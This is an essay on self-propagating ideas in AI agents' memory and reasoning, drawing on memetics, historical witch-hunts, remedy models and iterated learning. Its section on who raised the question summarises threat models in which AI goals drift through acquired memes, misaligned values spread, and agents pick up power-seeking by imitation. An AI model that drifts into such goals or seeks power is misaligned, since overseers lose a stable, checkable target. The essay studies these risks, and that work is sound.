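# Self-propagating ideas in an AI's beliefs and plans

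## What does it mean for an idea to spread because it is good at spreading?

A self-propagating idea gets reused because of its own effects, and those effects do not depend on whether it is true or useful. A chain letter, for example, spreads because it contains an instruction to send five copies to friends, whether or not the promised luck ever arrives.

Most scholarship on such ideas concerns human culture, where ideas pass from person to person. A similar question arises about an AI that reasons for a long time and keeps drawing on its own earlier conclusions. Some of those conclusions will turn up in its work far more often than others, which may be because they are better or for reasons that have little to do with their quality.

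### Dawkins's meme

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word *meme* for "a unit of cultural transmission, or a unit of imitation". His examples include tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. Most of the book is about genes, which become common when they cause more copies of themselves to be made, sometimes while harming the animal that carries them. Dawkins suggested that culture can work the same way. Biologists who wanted to explain a custom had looked for a benefit to the people who kept it, their group or their genes. They had overlooked the possibility that a custom takes its form "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

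One of Dawkins's examples is celibacy among priests. A gene for celibacy would die out, but the custom could persist if marriage took up time a priest would otherwise spend influencing his flock. Celibate priests would then win over more boys, some of whom would become celibate priests themselves. Dawkins offered this for the sake of argument, not as history.

Dawkins gives a cleaner example in a note he added in 1989. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins argues that the *s* and *k* of "sake" are easy to hear over the noise of a crowd. A child who doesn't know the words picks up those sounds and starts singing the wrong version too. The wrong version spreads even though nobody prefers it, which shows that an idea can spread by its own effects and still be harmless.

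In *Temes*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010) gives three conditions for this kind of selection in anything that people copy: the copies vary, they resemble what they were copied from, and only some of them are copied again. If all three hold, and the differences affect which ones are copied again, the variants that are copied more become more common, regardless of who benefits or is harmed.

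Scholars disagree about whether human culture meets these conditions, and Dawkins himself wrote in 1989 that he was not sure. Blackmore (2018), in *Gene and Meme*, reviews the main objections: that culture does not divide into units, that the comparison with genes misleads, and that people change ideas on purpose whereas genes mutate at random. She replies that a meme is "that which is imitated", large or small, and need not resemble a gene in other ways. The objection about units is much weaker for an AI that keeps written notes, since anyone can open the file and count the entries. The objection about deliberate change is stronger, because an AI that rewrites its notes does so for reasons, which may be good.

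### One mind as the population

In *The Origin and Evolution of Culture and Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Liane Gabora (1997) placed the whole process inside the individual. She counted anything that can occupy a moment of attention as a meme, even the discovery of a shorter route to work. She also pointed out that memes, unlike genes, carry no instructions for their own copying. The brain copies them, and it selects which ones to copy based on its needs and existing beliefs. So within a single mind, whatever copies an idea can also judge it. Unlike the child at the New Year's party, who had no means of checking the words, a mind that re-uses its own idea could often check it, at least in principle.

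Here, "the reasoner" means the AI together with any memory that it writes and later reads. The population is its beliefs, rules of thumb and sub-goals (goals it adopts as steps towards other goals). An idea succeeds when the reasoner uses it again or re-derives it, which means reaching the same idea by fresh reasoning without consulting a stored copy. Dawkins thought that memes compete mainly for a brain's time, since a person can attend to only one or a few things at once. A reasoner is similarly limited in how much it can consider together.

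An idea's value is how much better the reasoner achieves its own goals with the idea than without it. The idea's propagation advantage is any extra reuse that its value does not explain.

### How an AI agent keeps a rule

An AI agent works through a task in many steps and uses tools, for example to edit files or run programs. Today's leading agents run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text. After training, the model computes an output from an input and retains nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as memory-free behaviour, in which anything the model did not learn in training has to reach it through the input. This input is called the context, and its length is limited. During a session, the context fills up with what the agent has read and done. A new session starts without any of it.

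Developers work around this by storing notes. In the usual cycle, described in *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), the system extracts what seems important from a session, stores it as entries, and later retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the context. The text changes, but the model's internal settings stay fixed. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) notes that the agents maintain this text themselves, in forms that range from reflections on past attempts to libraries of skills. Removing old entries is harder than adding new ones, and Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, lists "learned forgetting" among the field's open problems.

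Anthropic's November 2026 documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes how the model keeps notes between sessions. Every session begins with a fresh context. As it works, the model writes notes for itself about such things as the user's corrections and the approaches the user has confirmed, choosing what to keep based on whether it would help in a future conversation. At the start of every session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less, of an index file that lists the notes, and the model opens other files when it needs them. When the index nears the limit, the software prompts the model to merge or drop stale entries. Otherwise a note stays until the user or the model edits or deletes it. The software deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a note can outlive the record of the events that led to it, and a later session may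 have no way to look up why it was written.

Suppose a coding agent works on a project that keeps a cache of earlier results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. When a test fails, the agent suspects that the cache is out of date and rebuilds it, and the test passes. The user approves, and the agent writes a note to "rebuild the cache before every test". Some months later, the agent is rebuilding the cache dozens of times a day, at three minutes each time, and has copied the rule into several other notes.

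### Four reasons why the rule might spread

The most favorable explanation is that the rule works. If most edits to the project leave the cache out of date, sessions that follow the rule waste less time on false alarms, and the three minutes it takes are worth spending. As the project grows and more of it depends on the cache, the rule becomes more useful, so the agent uses it more. This would explain the rule's spread without any propagation advantage.

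Alternatively, the rule may spread because it suits the model's habits of thought. Programmers often advise one another to clear a cache when something fails mysteriously, and a model that has learned from their writing may reach for the same remedy whether or not it fits. If someone deleted the note, a later session would soon write it again. Blackmore recounts a similar case from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who compared what happens when people copy a random scribble and a slightly wonky five-pointed star. The scribble degenerates as it passes down a chain of copyists, while the star tends towards the regular shape that everybody knows. Sperber concluded that people produce the star afresh each time and do not really copy it. Dawkins took the same example to show that familiar shapes make copying more accurate. If Sperber's account fits the cache rule, the rule's propagation advantage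 comes from the model's training and not from the rule's earlier uses.

A third possibility is that the rule only accompanied whatever made the test pass. In the session that produced the note, the agent may also have corrected a misspelt file name, and perhaps only that correction mattered. A note that lists what the agent did before the test passed will contain both steps. Gabora calls these "hitchhiker" features. The term comes from genetics, where a gene that does nothing useful can become common because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome. Even a harmful feature can last this way. Someone could check whether the agent's rule is a hitchhiker by rerunning the test with the file name corrected and the old cache left alone.

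In the remaining case, using the rule causes its further use. Suppose that every week the agent reviews its recent sessions and writes down what the successful ones had in common. Since it obeys the rule, every successful session includes a rebuild. The agent therefore finds that rebuilding goes with success, moves the rule to the top of its notes, and adds the word "always". It never runs a test without rebuilding first, so no session can show that the tests would have passed anyway. Real systems have features that could feed such a loop. For example, the coding agent Codex ranks its stored memories first by how often it has used them, according to OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), the notes that accompany its code.

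Only this last case is self-propagation in the strict sense, because only here do the rule's own effects cause the extra re-use. The rule may still be good, since a loop can spread a valuable rule as easily as a worthless one, but then only part of its popularity is due to its value. Several causes can also act on the same rule. It might first be copied along with the corrected file name, then recur because such familiar advice comes easily to the model, and then persist because of the weekly review.

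A rising count of uses is therefore weak evidence of self-propagation. To show self-propagation, an experimenter would have to keep the rule's usefulness the same and change only whether past use can affect future use. With the coding agent, the experimenter can easily do this by making it skip the rebuild in one session out of ten, chosen at random, and including the results in the weekly review. If the rule is worthless and only the loop sustains it, those results will be evidence against it, and an agent that weighs them properly should drop the rule.

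### Who raised the question for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo's Alignment Forum post *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (2020) compares memes to sailors and minds to ships in the age of sail. To predict where a ship will go, it helps most to know who is aboard, such as whether they are French or English, merchants or pirates. The size of the hold is less useful. It partly explains how the ship got its crew, but soldiers often sail in ships with large holds, and the current crew depends mainly on the ship's past encounters with other crews. On this view, what people do is best explained by the memes they hold and how they got them.

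When Kokotajlo applied the comparison to AI, he reached the worrying conclusion that a system may have no stable goal at all. If an AI's goal depends on the memes it currently holds, and those change with the memes it encounters, then its goal today is weak evidence of its goal next year. Testing before release would not resolve this, because a deployed AI will encounter ideas that never came up in training. He also expected smarter systems to host more complex memes, so success in training a simple system might not carry over to a capable one. This leaves open whether greater capability would also protect a system from bad ideas.

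The post's sailor analogy applies to more than self-propagating ideas. Just as a crew can be on board because it sails well, an AI whose conduct depends entirely on ideas it picked up may have picked them up for good reasons. The post gives no way to tell such an AI from one whose ideas spread through their own effects.

Daniel Filan objected in the comments that memes need a population to spread in. He wrote that a single powerful AI surrounded by programs as simple as spreadsheets would have nobody to exchange memes with, but that many similar AI systems might form their own pool. Kokotajlo replied with a scenario in which a few early AIs host ordinary human memes and seem well behaved, but after many AIs come into use, different memes turn out to flourish among them.

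Neither of them discussed an agent with stored notes, and such an agent weakens Filan's objection. Each session receives nothing from the previous one except its notes, so the sessions form a population of a sort. It is an unusual population because the same model reads the notes in every session. A note that appeals to the model once is likely to appeal to it every time, which will make the model's habits of thought hard to distinguish from true self-propagation.

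Donald Hobson made the simpler objection that memes' strong effect on human behaviour does not show that they will strongly affect AI behaviour. Kokotajlo answered that he was only raising a possibility and asking what would follow from it, and invited arguments that AIs would be less susceptible than people. I think Hobson's objection still holds.

Even conclusive evidence that harmful beliefs spread among people would not affect it. The loop in the weekly review, however, requires only an agent that draws lessons from records of its own behaviour. It does not depend on human psychology, and researchers can look for it directly in AI systems.

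Two years later Kokotajlo coached a team at the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups try out research on AI risk. The team's members, Farlow, Rush and Ceruti, published their work in 2022 as a series called *Machines vs Memes*. They started from the distinction between the goal that developers train a system for and the goal that the trained system comes to pursue. They drew a parallel with evolution, which favours people who have children. People come to desire sex, and contraception lets them satisfy that desire without having children. The team added a third goal, the "memetic objective", which is the spread of the ideas themselves. Their example is religion, which can spread by teaching whether or not it increases the number of births. They expected ideas to become more likely to spread in this way in AI as systems grow more connected, and they warned that this might appear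 only after testing. *Machines vs Memes Part 3*, the last part of the series, suggests that agents could pick up a tendency to seek power by imitating other agents.

The team described themselves as non-experts in AI safety, and their case for a third objective rests on analogy. Dawkins insisted that talk of what genes are "trying" to do is shorthand for which genes end up common, and a meme's "objective" should be read the same way. In the coding agent's notes, a memetic objective would be only a drift towards whichever rules get re-read, even if nothing aims at it. Redwood Research's later post *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, which cites the project, called the risk "currently speculative" and reported no clear concrete examples.

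## What have studies of human culture found about harmful beliefs that spread?

People have kept harmful customs for generations. Physicians bled their patients, courts burned witches, and psychologists kept running experiments too small to detect the effects they were looking for. Scholars of culture disagree about why such customs last. Some think the customs have features that help them spread even though they harm people. Others think people pick them up as a side effect of ways of learning that are usually helpful.

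### Parasites or by-products

In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins (1991) compared some beliefs to computer viruses. Any virus needs surroundings that copy information accurately and obey the instructions in it. Dawkins argued that human brains do both, though less reliably than computers. People copy speech well enough for regional accents to persist, and most children take up their parents' religious practices. He expected successful "mind viruses" to be hard for the believer to notice and to spread in groups of ideas that support one another, as when a doctrine comes with the teaching that believing without evidence is a virtue.

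The evidence in the essay is weaker than the claim. Children do get their religion from their parents, but that doesn't show that the religion harms them, or that anything about it helps it spread. They also get their language from their parents, and people don't consider it a parasite. In *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, Percival objects that Dawkins plays down the role of truth and logic in deciding which theories survive.

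The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson started with how people learn. Working everything out for oneself is slow and sometimes dangerous, so people copy others, using rules of thumb to choose whom to copy. Scott-Phillips (2022), in *Biological adaptations for culture*, describes two that researchers often discuss: prestige bias, which means copying people of high standing, and conformity bias, which means copying the majority. On average these rules bring in good information. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* credits part of our species' success to what people learn from one another, and treats useless remedies as an anomaly. But the same rules sometimes lead people to adopt bad customs. Someone who imitates a successful hunter may take up his lucky charm along with his arrows, and someone who follows the majority may adopt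 a practice that suited conditions a generation ago.

On the by-product account, a harmful custom needs no special features to spread. It should turn up where results are hard to judge, or where admired people happen to have it, and it should spread about as well as a harmless custom in the same position. On the parasite account, harmful customs that spread widely should have features that cause them to spread. Removing such a feature should slow the spread, even if the same admired people keep the custom. The accounts also suggest different remedies. If the learning rule is at fault, changing it has a drawback, because someone who stops copying successful people loses their good advice as well as their bad. Both accounts could be true of the same custom.

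### Remedies that stay on display

*From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how remedies spread. A sick person tries a remedy, and some of the other sick people who see it in use take it up. Observers copy it at the same rate whether or not it works, because they can't easily tell. The patient may have had a different illness, or may have been about to recover anyway. Patients do judge their own results, and the more slowly they recover, the sooner they give the remedy up.

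In the simplest version, people fall ill once and display the remedy only while they are ill. The average number of people that one user converts is then:

converts per user = conversion rate ÷ (recovery rate + abandonment rate + death rate)

Patients recover faster with a better remedy, which shortens the time they display it to others, but they are also less likely to abandon it, which lengthens that time. Which remedy spreads best depends on which effect is larger.

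This example uses rates close to the paper's defaults and ignores deaths, which are rare. Untreated illness lasts two months on average, a patient wins one convert for each month of displaying a remedy, and people give up a useless remedy after an average of six months. Patients therefore stop displaying the useless remedy at a rate of 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 per month, so they display it for a month and a half on average and win 1.5 converts. A remedy that halves the illness to one month wins only one convert, even if nobody abandons it. If patients are slow enough to abandon their remedies, the remedy that spreads best is one that slows recovery.

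Good remedies do better under other conditions. If people keep displaying a remedy after they recover, a quick cure no longer shortens the time others see it. If the illness keeps returning, people who found something that works will use it each time. And if observers could reliably identify effective remedies, only those would spread, so the result depends on how hard it is to judge someone else's treatment. Tanaka and colleagues cite real practices in support, such as eating a vulture for syphilis and burning the legs of lame horses. These examples show that useless remedies exist, which every account predicts, but not that they spread by staying on display.

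Tanaka and colleagues reject the "selfish meme" explanation, arguing that it would require people to prefer treatments that don't work. Their model shows that ineffective treatments can spread without such a preference. A remedy that prolongs illness is self-propagating in the sense used here, because the longer illness leads more people to adopt the remedy. A remedy that has no effect is a borderline case, since the illness would have lasted as long without it.

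A long session log could have the same effect as the long illness on an AI that learns from its own past. Suppose a network fault makes a test fail at random, and the coding agent with the cache rule rebuilds the cache eight times before the test happens to pass. A real repair would have appeared in the log once. If the agent later draws its lessons from whatever appears most often in the logs, the useless step will look far more important than the repair. The effect disappears if the agent counts how many problems each step solved per use.

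### Witch-hunts and named accomplices

Between 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) argue in *‘Viral’ Hunts?* that the beliefs behind the trials had evolved features that kept the trials going.

People believed that witches had made a pact with the Devil and could cause disease or ruin a harvest, so an ordinary misfortune could start a case. Because witches were thought to work in secret, the authorities treated witchcraft as an exceptional crime and lifted the usual limits on torture, which made confessions far more likely. Witches also supposedly met at night gatherings called sabbats, so interrogators assumed that anyone who confessed knew other witches and demanded their names. The people named became the next suspects, and they could come from distant villages because witches were believed to fly.

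Hofhuis and Boudry think this system arose without anyone designing it. Ideas about witches varied from place to place, and the variants that produced the largest hunts got the most publicity, so people elsewhere adopted them. Their main example is the city of Trier around 1590. Inquisitors in earlier trials had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from a suspect, but one suspect in the Trier region named 60. The hunt killed hundreds of people, including the university's president, Dietrich Flade, who had supervised witch trials himself. News sheets and sermons spread the story across Germany, and a bishop who had taken part, Peter Binsfeld, wrote a widely used book on how to persecute witches. Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg later held similar large hunts. In Holland, by contrast, people who believed in the sabbat at all pictured something like a modest dance nearby with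 a few witches, and a hunt there rarely led to more than a few executions.

Earlier scholars had looked for people who gained from the witch hunts, such as the clergy, the rich, or men who wanted to keep women in their place. Hofhuis and Boudry argue that the documents show frightened people and no hidden plan. About a quarter of the victims were men, and the persecutors rarely got the victims' property. The hunts did not strengthen the communities that held them either. Large hunts left towns divided and afraid, and seldom struck the same place twice. Even Heinrich Kramer, a friar who keenly promoted witch-hunting, seems not to have understood what made it grow. His *Hammer of Witches*, published in 1487, mentioned the sabbat only in passing, and a long lull in the trials followed. But historians have suggested other reasons why he wrote so little about the sabbat, including the book's rigid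 scholastic format.

The study rests on other historians' research and doesn't count beliefs and hunts across many towns. Holland differed from Trier in more than its idea of the sabbat, and Trier is in the study because its hunt was enormous. The authors also rule out chance because the beliefs seem too well suited to spreading, which is a risky inference in hindsight. A stronger test would record what people in many towns believed before any trial began, then check whether belief in large sabbats and night flight predicts the size of the hunts that followed.

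In this case the belief is re-used because the method of inquiry confirms it whether or not it is true, and each confirmation leads to new cases. A reasoner could do the same by searching its own records only for evidence that fits the belief. Suppose the coding agent responds to every failure by looking for an out-of-date cached file. A large cache usually contains some old files, so the agent nearly always finds one. It records another confirmed case, then checks every part of the program that reads that file and finds more old files there.

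### Research methods that yield more papers

Dawkins exempted science from his comparison with viruses because, he wrote, scientists choose among ideas by exacting standards such as evidence and repeatability. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) looked instead at how universities choose which scientists to hire and promote. If scientists get laboratories and train students because of their publications, the methods that yield the most publications will spread, whether or not they find the truth.

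Smaldino and McElreath's evidence concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Methodologists have complained since 1962 that psychology studies have too little of it. The pair collected 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times in four. Power showed no sign of improvement over the decades. This fits their explanation, but it also fits more ordinary ones, such as the cost of recruiting more participants. They call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and they used a simulation to check that their explanation could work.

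The simulation contains 100 laboratories, and none of them cheats. Each has a level of effort between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives (results that seem to support a false hypothesis), but also fewer studies. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and a laboratory with a power of 0.8 detects 80% of the true ones. For each 100 opportunities to start a study, the paper's formulas then give these figures for a careful and a hasty laboratory:

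| | Careful (effort 75) | Hasty (effort 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 5% | 20% |
| Publishable results | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of those results that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes two and a half times as much as the careful one. Because the simulation assumes that haste doesn't reduce statistical power, the hasty laboratory makes slightly more true discoveries, about six compared with five, but they are mixed in with nearly fourteen false ones.

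At every step, Smaldino and McElreath's program removes the oldest of ten randomly drawn laboratories. It then draws another ten and copies the one with the most accumulated credit, making small random changes to its methods. Over a million steps, the laboratories' effort fell and the share of false findings rose. Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies, under rules that strongly favoured doing so. Journals accepted every repeat, and a laboratory whose finding failed lost 100 times the credit it had earned for it. Effort still fell, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were repeats.

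They explain this with a simpler version of the simulation in which the laboratories don't evolve. When repeats are common enough, careful laboratories can earn more on average than hasty ones, but the highest earners are still hasty laboratories that nobody has caught. The main simulation copies the highest earner out of ten, so it copies these hasty laboratories.

The harmful methods spread because they produce more of whatever they are selected for. The same could happen to a reasoner that keeps the methods from its highest-scoring sessions. If a loose check lets more tasks count as finished, sessions that used it will tend to score highest, along with some that were lucky. Ranking methods by their average score would remove much of the luck, but it wouldn't correct for the loose check unless later evidence showed which of the finished tasks had failed.

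### Can anyone test a harmful-meme explanation?

Critics have long complained that talk of harmful memes explains nothing. Blackmore (1999) wrote in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that false and even harmful ideas have power over us "because they are good replicators". This is circular if the only sign that an idea is a good replicator is how far it has spread. In 2000, the philosopher Mary Midgley argued that understanding witch-hunts means looking into what people felt and intended, and that memes add nothing to the explanation. A reader who commented on Stewart-Williams's *The Case for Memetics* had read the witch-hunt study but was not persuaded, and asked what observation could disprove the theory.

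The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected to the idea that memes have purposes of their own. Human minds have purposes, and so, in a loose sense, do the genes that built them. When people learn from one another there will be accidents and side effects, but she saw no reason why these should systematically produce memes with different purposes.

Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, accept that talk of cultural parasites is "vacuous" unless someone can meet this challenge. They give up the view that all culture consists of selfish memes, and they don't count a custom as a parasite just because it is bad for biological fitness. Contraception, for instance, reduces the number of children people have, but it serves the purposes of those who use it. They make the narrower claim that cultural evolution has shaped certain systems of false belief in ways that work against the believers'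 interests. Their example is again witchcraft.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett agrees in *Comment on Boudry* (2018), where he points to the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass. The fluke understands nothing, but natural selection favoured flukes that had this effect on ants. Dennett argues that a meme can evolve in the same mindless way. He also grants that the meme view is often of little use for modern culture, where people design so many ideas on purpose. Historians would have to determine whether witch beliefs evolved mindlessly, since the fluke shows only that selection can produce such effects without foresight.

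The narrower claim is not circular, because a historian can find out whether the people of a town believed in large sabbats without knowing how many witches they burned. The explanation would be wrong if such beliefs had no connection with the size or fame of later hunts. The complaint about explanations made up after the fact is stronger, since Hofhuis and Boudry knew how the hunts had turned out when they chose the features that mattered.

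The remedy model has the advantage of making predictions about remedies its authors never examined. Other things being equal, treatments people use only when sick should work less well than those they also use when healthy. Remedies for recurring complaints should work better than remedies for illnesses people get only once. Researchers could check both predictions against clinical trials.

### What does not carry over to a single reasoner

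In each of these cases, the people who spread the custom either couldn't see the harm it did or didn't suffer it themselves. People who saw a neighbour take the remedy couldn't know how the neighbour would have done without it. Interrogators sent other people to the stake, at least until the accusations reached men like Flade. Hasty work advances the careers of the scientists in one laboratory, while other scientists lose months on its false findings.

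A single reasoner has one set of goals and bears the consequences of its own bad rules. The agent that wrote the cache rule loses three minutes at every rebuild, and no competitor gains from it, so the conflict between a scientist's career and the progress of science has no direct counterpart here. A similar conflict can arise if the reasoner judges its work by a measure that departs from its goals, such as the number of tasks it has marked as finished.

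If a reasoner keeps logs and sometimes leaves out a remedy, it can also count from its own records how often the problem went away without the remedy. No patient in the model of Tanaka and colleagues could do this. When the reasoner decides that a rule is bad, it can delete every copy, whereas nobody could have removed belief in the sabbat from every mind in Germany.

The witch hunts of the early seventeenth century grew so large that they provoked resistance, and critics made increasingly careful arguments against the legal procedures. By then, many places in Europe had held only small hunts or none, and people there could see what had happened elsewhere. A reasoner working alone is worse off in this respect, because it has no neighbours with different habits to learn from unless someone else reads its notes.

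## When does a worse idea crowd out a better one?

A reasoner that suffers the consequences of its own bad rules has a reason to prefer good ones, but that reason may be too weak to make the better rule win. Suppose the coding agent has two rules for dealing with a failed test. One is to read the error message first, and the other is to rebuild the cache. Reading the message works more often, but the cache rule gets extra reuse for reasons unrelated to whether it works. Which rule comes to dominate depends on how large each advantage is.

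### A race between two rules

A small model with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Each idea has a weight in memory, which stands for how readily the reasoner uses it. Every round multiplies that weight by a growth factor:

growth factor = 1 + a·v + b − d

Here *v* is the idea's success rate, and *a* is how strongly success leads to more use. The propagation advantage is *b*, and *d* is the weight an idea loses when the reasoner checks it and finds fault. Since memory and attention are limited, what counts is an idea's share of the total weight. The idea with the larger factor gains share even if both are growing. The worse idea therefore gains share when:

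(its extra b) − (its extra d) > a × (its shortfall in v)

Let *a* be 0.10. Reading the error message works 70% of the time and has no propagation advantage, so its factor per round is 1 + 0.07 = 1.07. Rebuilding the cache works 40% of the time but has a propagation advantage of 0.05, so its factor is 1 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 1.09. Its lower success rate lowers its factor by 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 its propagation advantage adds.

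If the cache rule starts with 1% of the total weight, the ratio of its weight to the other rule's is 1 to 99. Each round multiplies that ratio by 1.09 ÷ 1.07, an increase of about 1.9%, so the cache rule reaches half the total after about 248 rounds, or roughly eight months for an agent that revises its notes once a day. Starting at 0.1% would add only about 125 rounds. By the halfway point, the agent's average success rate has fallen from almost 0.70 to 0.55, although it rewarded success in every round.

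| | Error-message rule | Cache rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.07 | 1.09 | Cache rule reaches half after 248 rounds |
| Checks cost the cache rule 0.03 | 1.07 | 1.06 | Cache rule loses share |
| Checks cost both rules 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 | Cache rule reaches half after 241 rounds |
| Success counts twice as much (a = 0.20) | 1.14 | 1.13 | Cache rule loses share |

Checking helps only if it suppresses the worse rule more than the better one. For instance, discarding old notes at random doesn't help the better rule. Rewarding success more strongly (a larger *a*) works here because *v* is the true success rate. If the agent measures success badly, a larger *a* could make the wrong rule spread faster.

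The model leaves out chance, which can wipe out a rule that exists in only one or two notes. It also assumes that a rule stays the same however often the reasoner uses it, which is doubtful for an agent that rewrites its notes.

### Selection and transformation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for use in evolutionary biology, allows for ideas that change. It applies to any population whose members have a property that someone can measure. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, use it for ideas that pass between people. With *w* for an idea's growth factor and *z* for the property of interest, it reads:

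(average w) × (change in average z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

The first term on the right, Cov(w, z), is selection. It is the covariance between growth and the property, and it is positive when ideas with more of the property get more re-use. The second term, E(w·Δz), is transformation. Δz is how much an idea's own *z* changes when the reasoner re-uses it, and the term averages those changes, weighted by each idea's growth.

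Let *z* be the success rate when the two rules have equal weight. The average growth factor is 1.08 and the covariance is −0.0015, so selection lowers the average success rate by about 0.0014 that round. Suppose the agent also improves the cache rule whenever it applies it, for example by adding an exception, and this raises the rule's success rate from 0.40 to 0.41. Transformation then adds about 0.0050, so the average success rate rises by a little under 0.004 overall, even though the worse rule is still gaining share.

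The equation describes change without identifying its causes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for the training of language models, where the population consists of possible answers and each training step makes some of them more probable. In a simple simulation, they rewarded answers for quality alone and gave some answers a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when better answers tended to have it, and rarer when worse answers did. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. The equation's selection term closely matched the measured change in how far wrong suggestions swayed the model.

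The covariance can thus be positive for a trait that spreads only because it accompanies something else, like the rebuild that happened to accompany a corrected file name. Soubki and colleagues could also set the transformation term to zero in these tests, because the same answer to the same question has the same trait whichever version of the model produces it. With an agent's notes, the transformation term may be larger than the covariance term.

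### Sperber's objection

Dan Sperber argued that in human culture the transformation of ideas usually overwhelms selection among them. In Henrich and Boyd's account of this argument, which the anthropologists Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer shared, people infer the idea behind what they see somebody do rather than copying it. Their inferences are often inaccurate and tend towards a few forms that human minds find easy. This tendency is called attraction, and the forms, such as the regular five-pointed star, are called attractors.

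If Sperber is right about a reasoner's ideas, a rule would be common because the reasoner keeps arriving at it, and differences in re-use between the two rules would have little effect.

How much of this applies to an AI agent depends on how its memory works. *Defining and explaining culture* (Sperber and Claidière, 2008) discusses the roles of preservative and constructive processes in transmission, and an agent has both. A memory file preserves a note word for word, which human memory can't do reliably. But the model has to interpret the note each time it reads it, and it constructs a new text when it merges several notes. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that often rewrite their notes.

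In their reply to Sperber, Henrich and Boyd accept his premises but reject his conclusion. One of their examples is contracts between farmers and landowners in Illinois, nearly all of which split the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favour. They suppose that whole-number ratios are easier to remember, so a person who hears of a different split will recall it as closer to one of the two familiar ones. In their model, an idea is a number between 0 and 1, with an attractor at each end. A learner who observes someone's idea adopts a value halfway between that idea and the attractor on its side of a dividing line. Selection is much weaker, with a person at 1 only 5% more likely to be copied than a person at 0.

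After five rounds, rebuilding has removed all but about 3% of the original distance, and nearly everyone is at one end or the other. Strong attraction has now produced the distinct, stable ideas that selection requires, and it has little further effect. The population then behaves like the two rules in the race, with growth factors of 1.05 and 1, and the faster-growing idea, at position 1, takes over. In their simulation of 200 people, this happened even though about 60% began on the other side of the line.

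An idea can last in a population even when people often copy it inaccurately. Suppose there are two competing ideas, and a learner mistakes one for the other one time in five, but observes ten people and adopts the idea that seems most common. If everyone in the population holds the same idea, only about 2% of learners end up with the other one. An agent that reads ten old logs and keeps the most common rule would get the same protection from its own misreadings. But this way of learning preserves whatever is already common, so it can keep a rare good rule from spreading as easily as a rare bad one.

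Even rebuilding that usually makes an idea worse can lead to improvement, if learners can recognise the best version. In another of their models, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies fall short by a typical amount α and vary by an amount β, and a few turn out better than the original by luck. With N learners, the average skill changes each round by:

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

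If α is 3 and β is 1, a group of five learners loses 0.8 per round, while a group of twenty gains nearly 0.6. A reasoner that drafts twenty versions of a rule and builds on the best one could improve the rule in the same way, if it can tell which version is best.

Henrich and Boyd say that their reply to Sperber depends on there being at least two attractors. It also depends on a feature of their model that matters more for an AI, which is that rebuilding an idea moves it towards the attractor on its own side of the line between them and never across. People in the model therefore change sides only by copying someone on the other side. But a reasoner that is told an idea on one side might well conclude one on the other.

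### Chains that drift to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains of learners in which the hypothesis can change from one learner to the next. Each learner sees data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis, and produces data for the next. All the learners start with the same prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. They update it by Bayes' rule to get the posterior, their probabilities after seeing the data. Each learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, so it picks a hypothesis with a 70% posterior 70% of the time.

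In a coding-agent version of their main example, each session leaves the next one only a single example of a failed test. A session attributes the failure to either the cache or the network, and the model's prior for the cache is 60%. Half of all examples look the same whichever is the cause. Of the rest, 95% point to the cause believed by the session that wrote them.

A session that reads an uninformative example stays at 60% for the cache. An example that points to the cache raises this to 0.95 × 0.6 ÷ (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4), or about 97%. One that points to the network lowers it to about 7%. So if the previous session blamed the network, the chance that the next one blames the cache is:

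(0.5 × 0.60) + (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.97) + (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.07) ≈ 0.36

By the same calculation, a session that follows one blaming the cache has a 24% chance of blaming the network. Switches in the two directions balance when 60% of sessions blame the cache, which matches the prior, since 0.6 × 0.24 equals 0.4 × 0.36. If the first session blamed the network, the chance that a session blames the cache is 36% in the second, then 50%, 56% and 58% in the next three. The chance approaches the prior because the first session's evidence enters only once, while the prior acts at every step. Griffiths and Kalish proved that this happens with any number of hypotheses, unless the chain can get stuck.

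This calculation doesn't include the true cause of the failures. Each session's example reflects only what that session believed, so the chain settles at 60% even if the network causes every failure. Here a worse idea can crowd out a better one without reward, a propagation advantage or copying, simply because the model was inclined towards it from the start.

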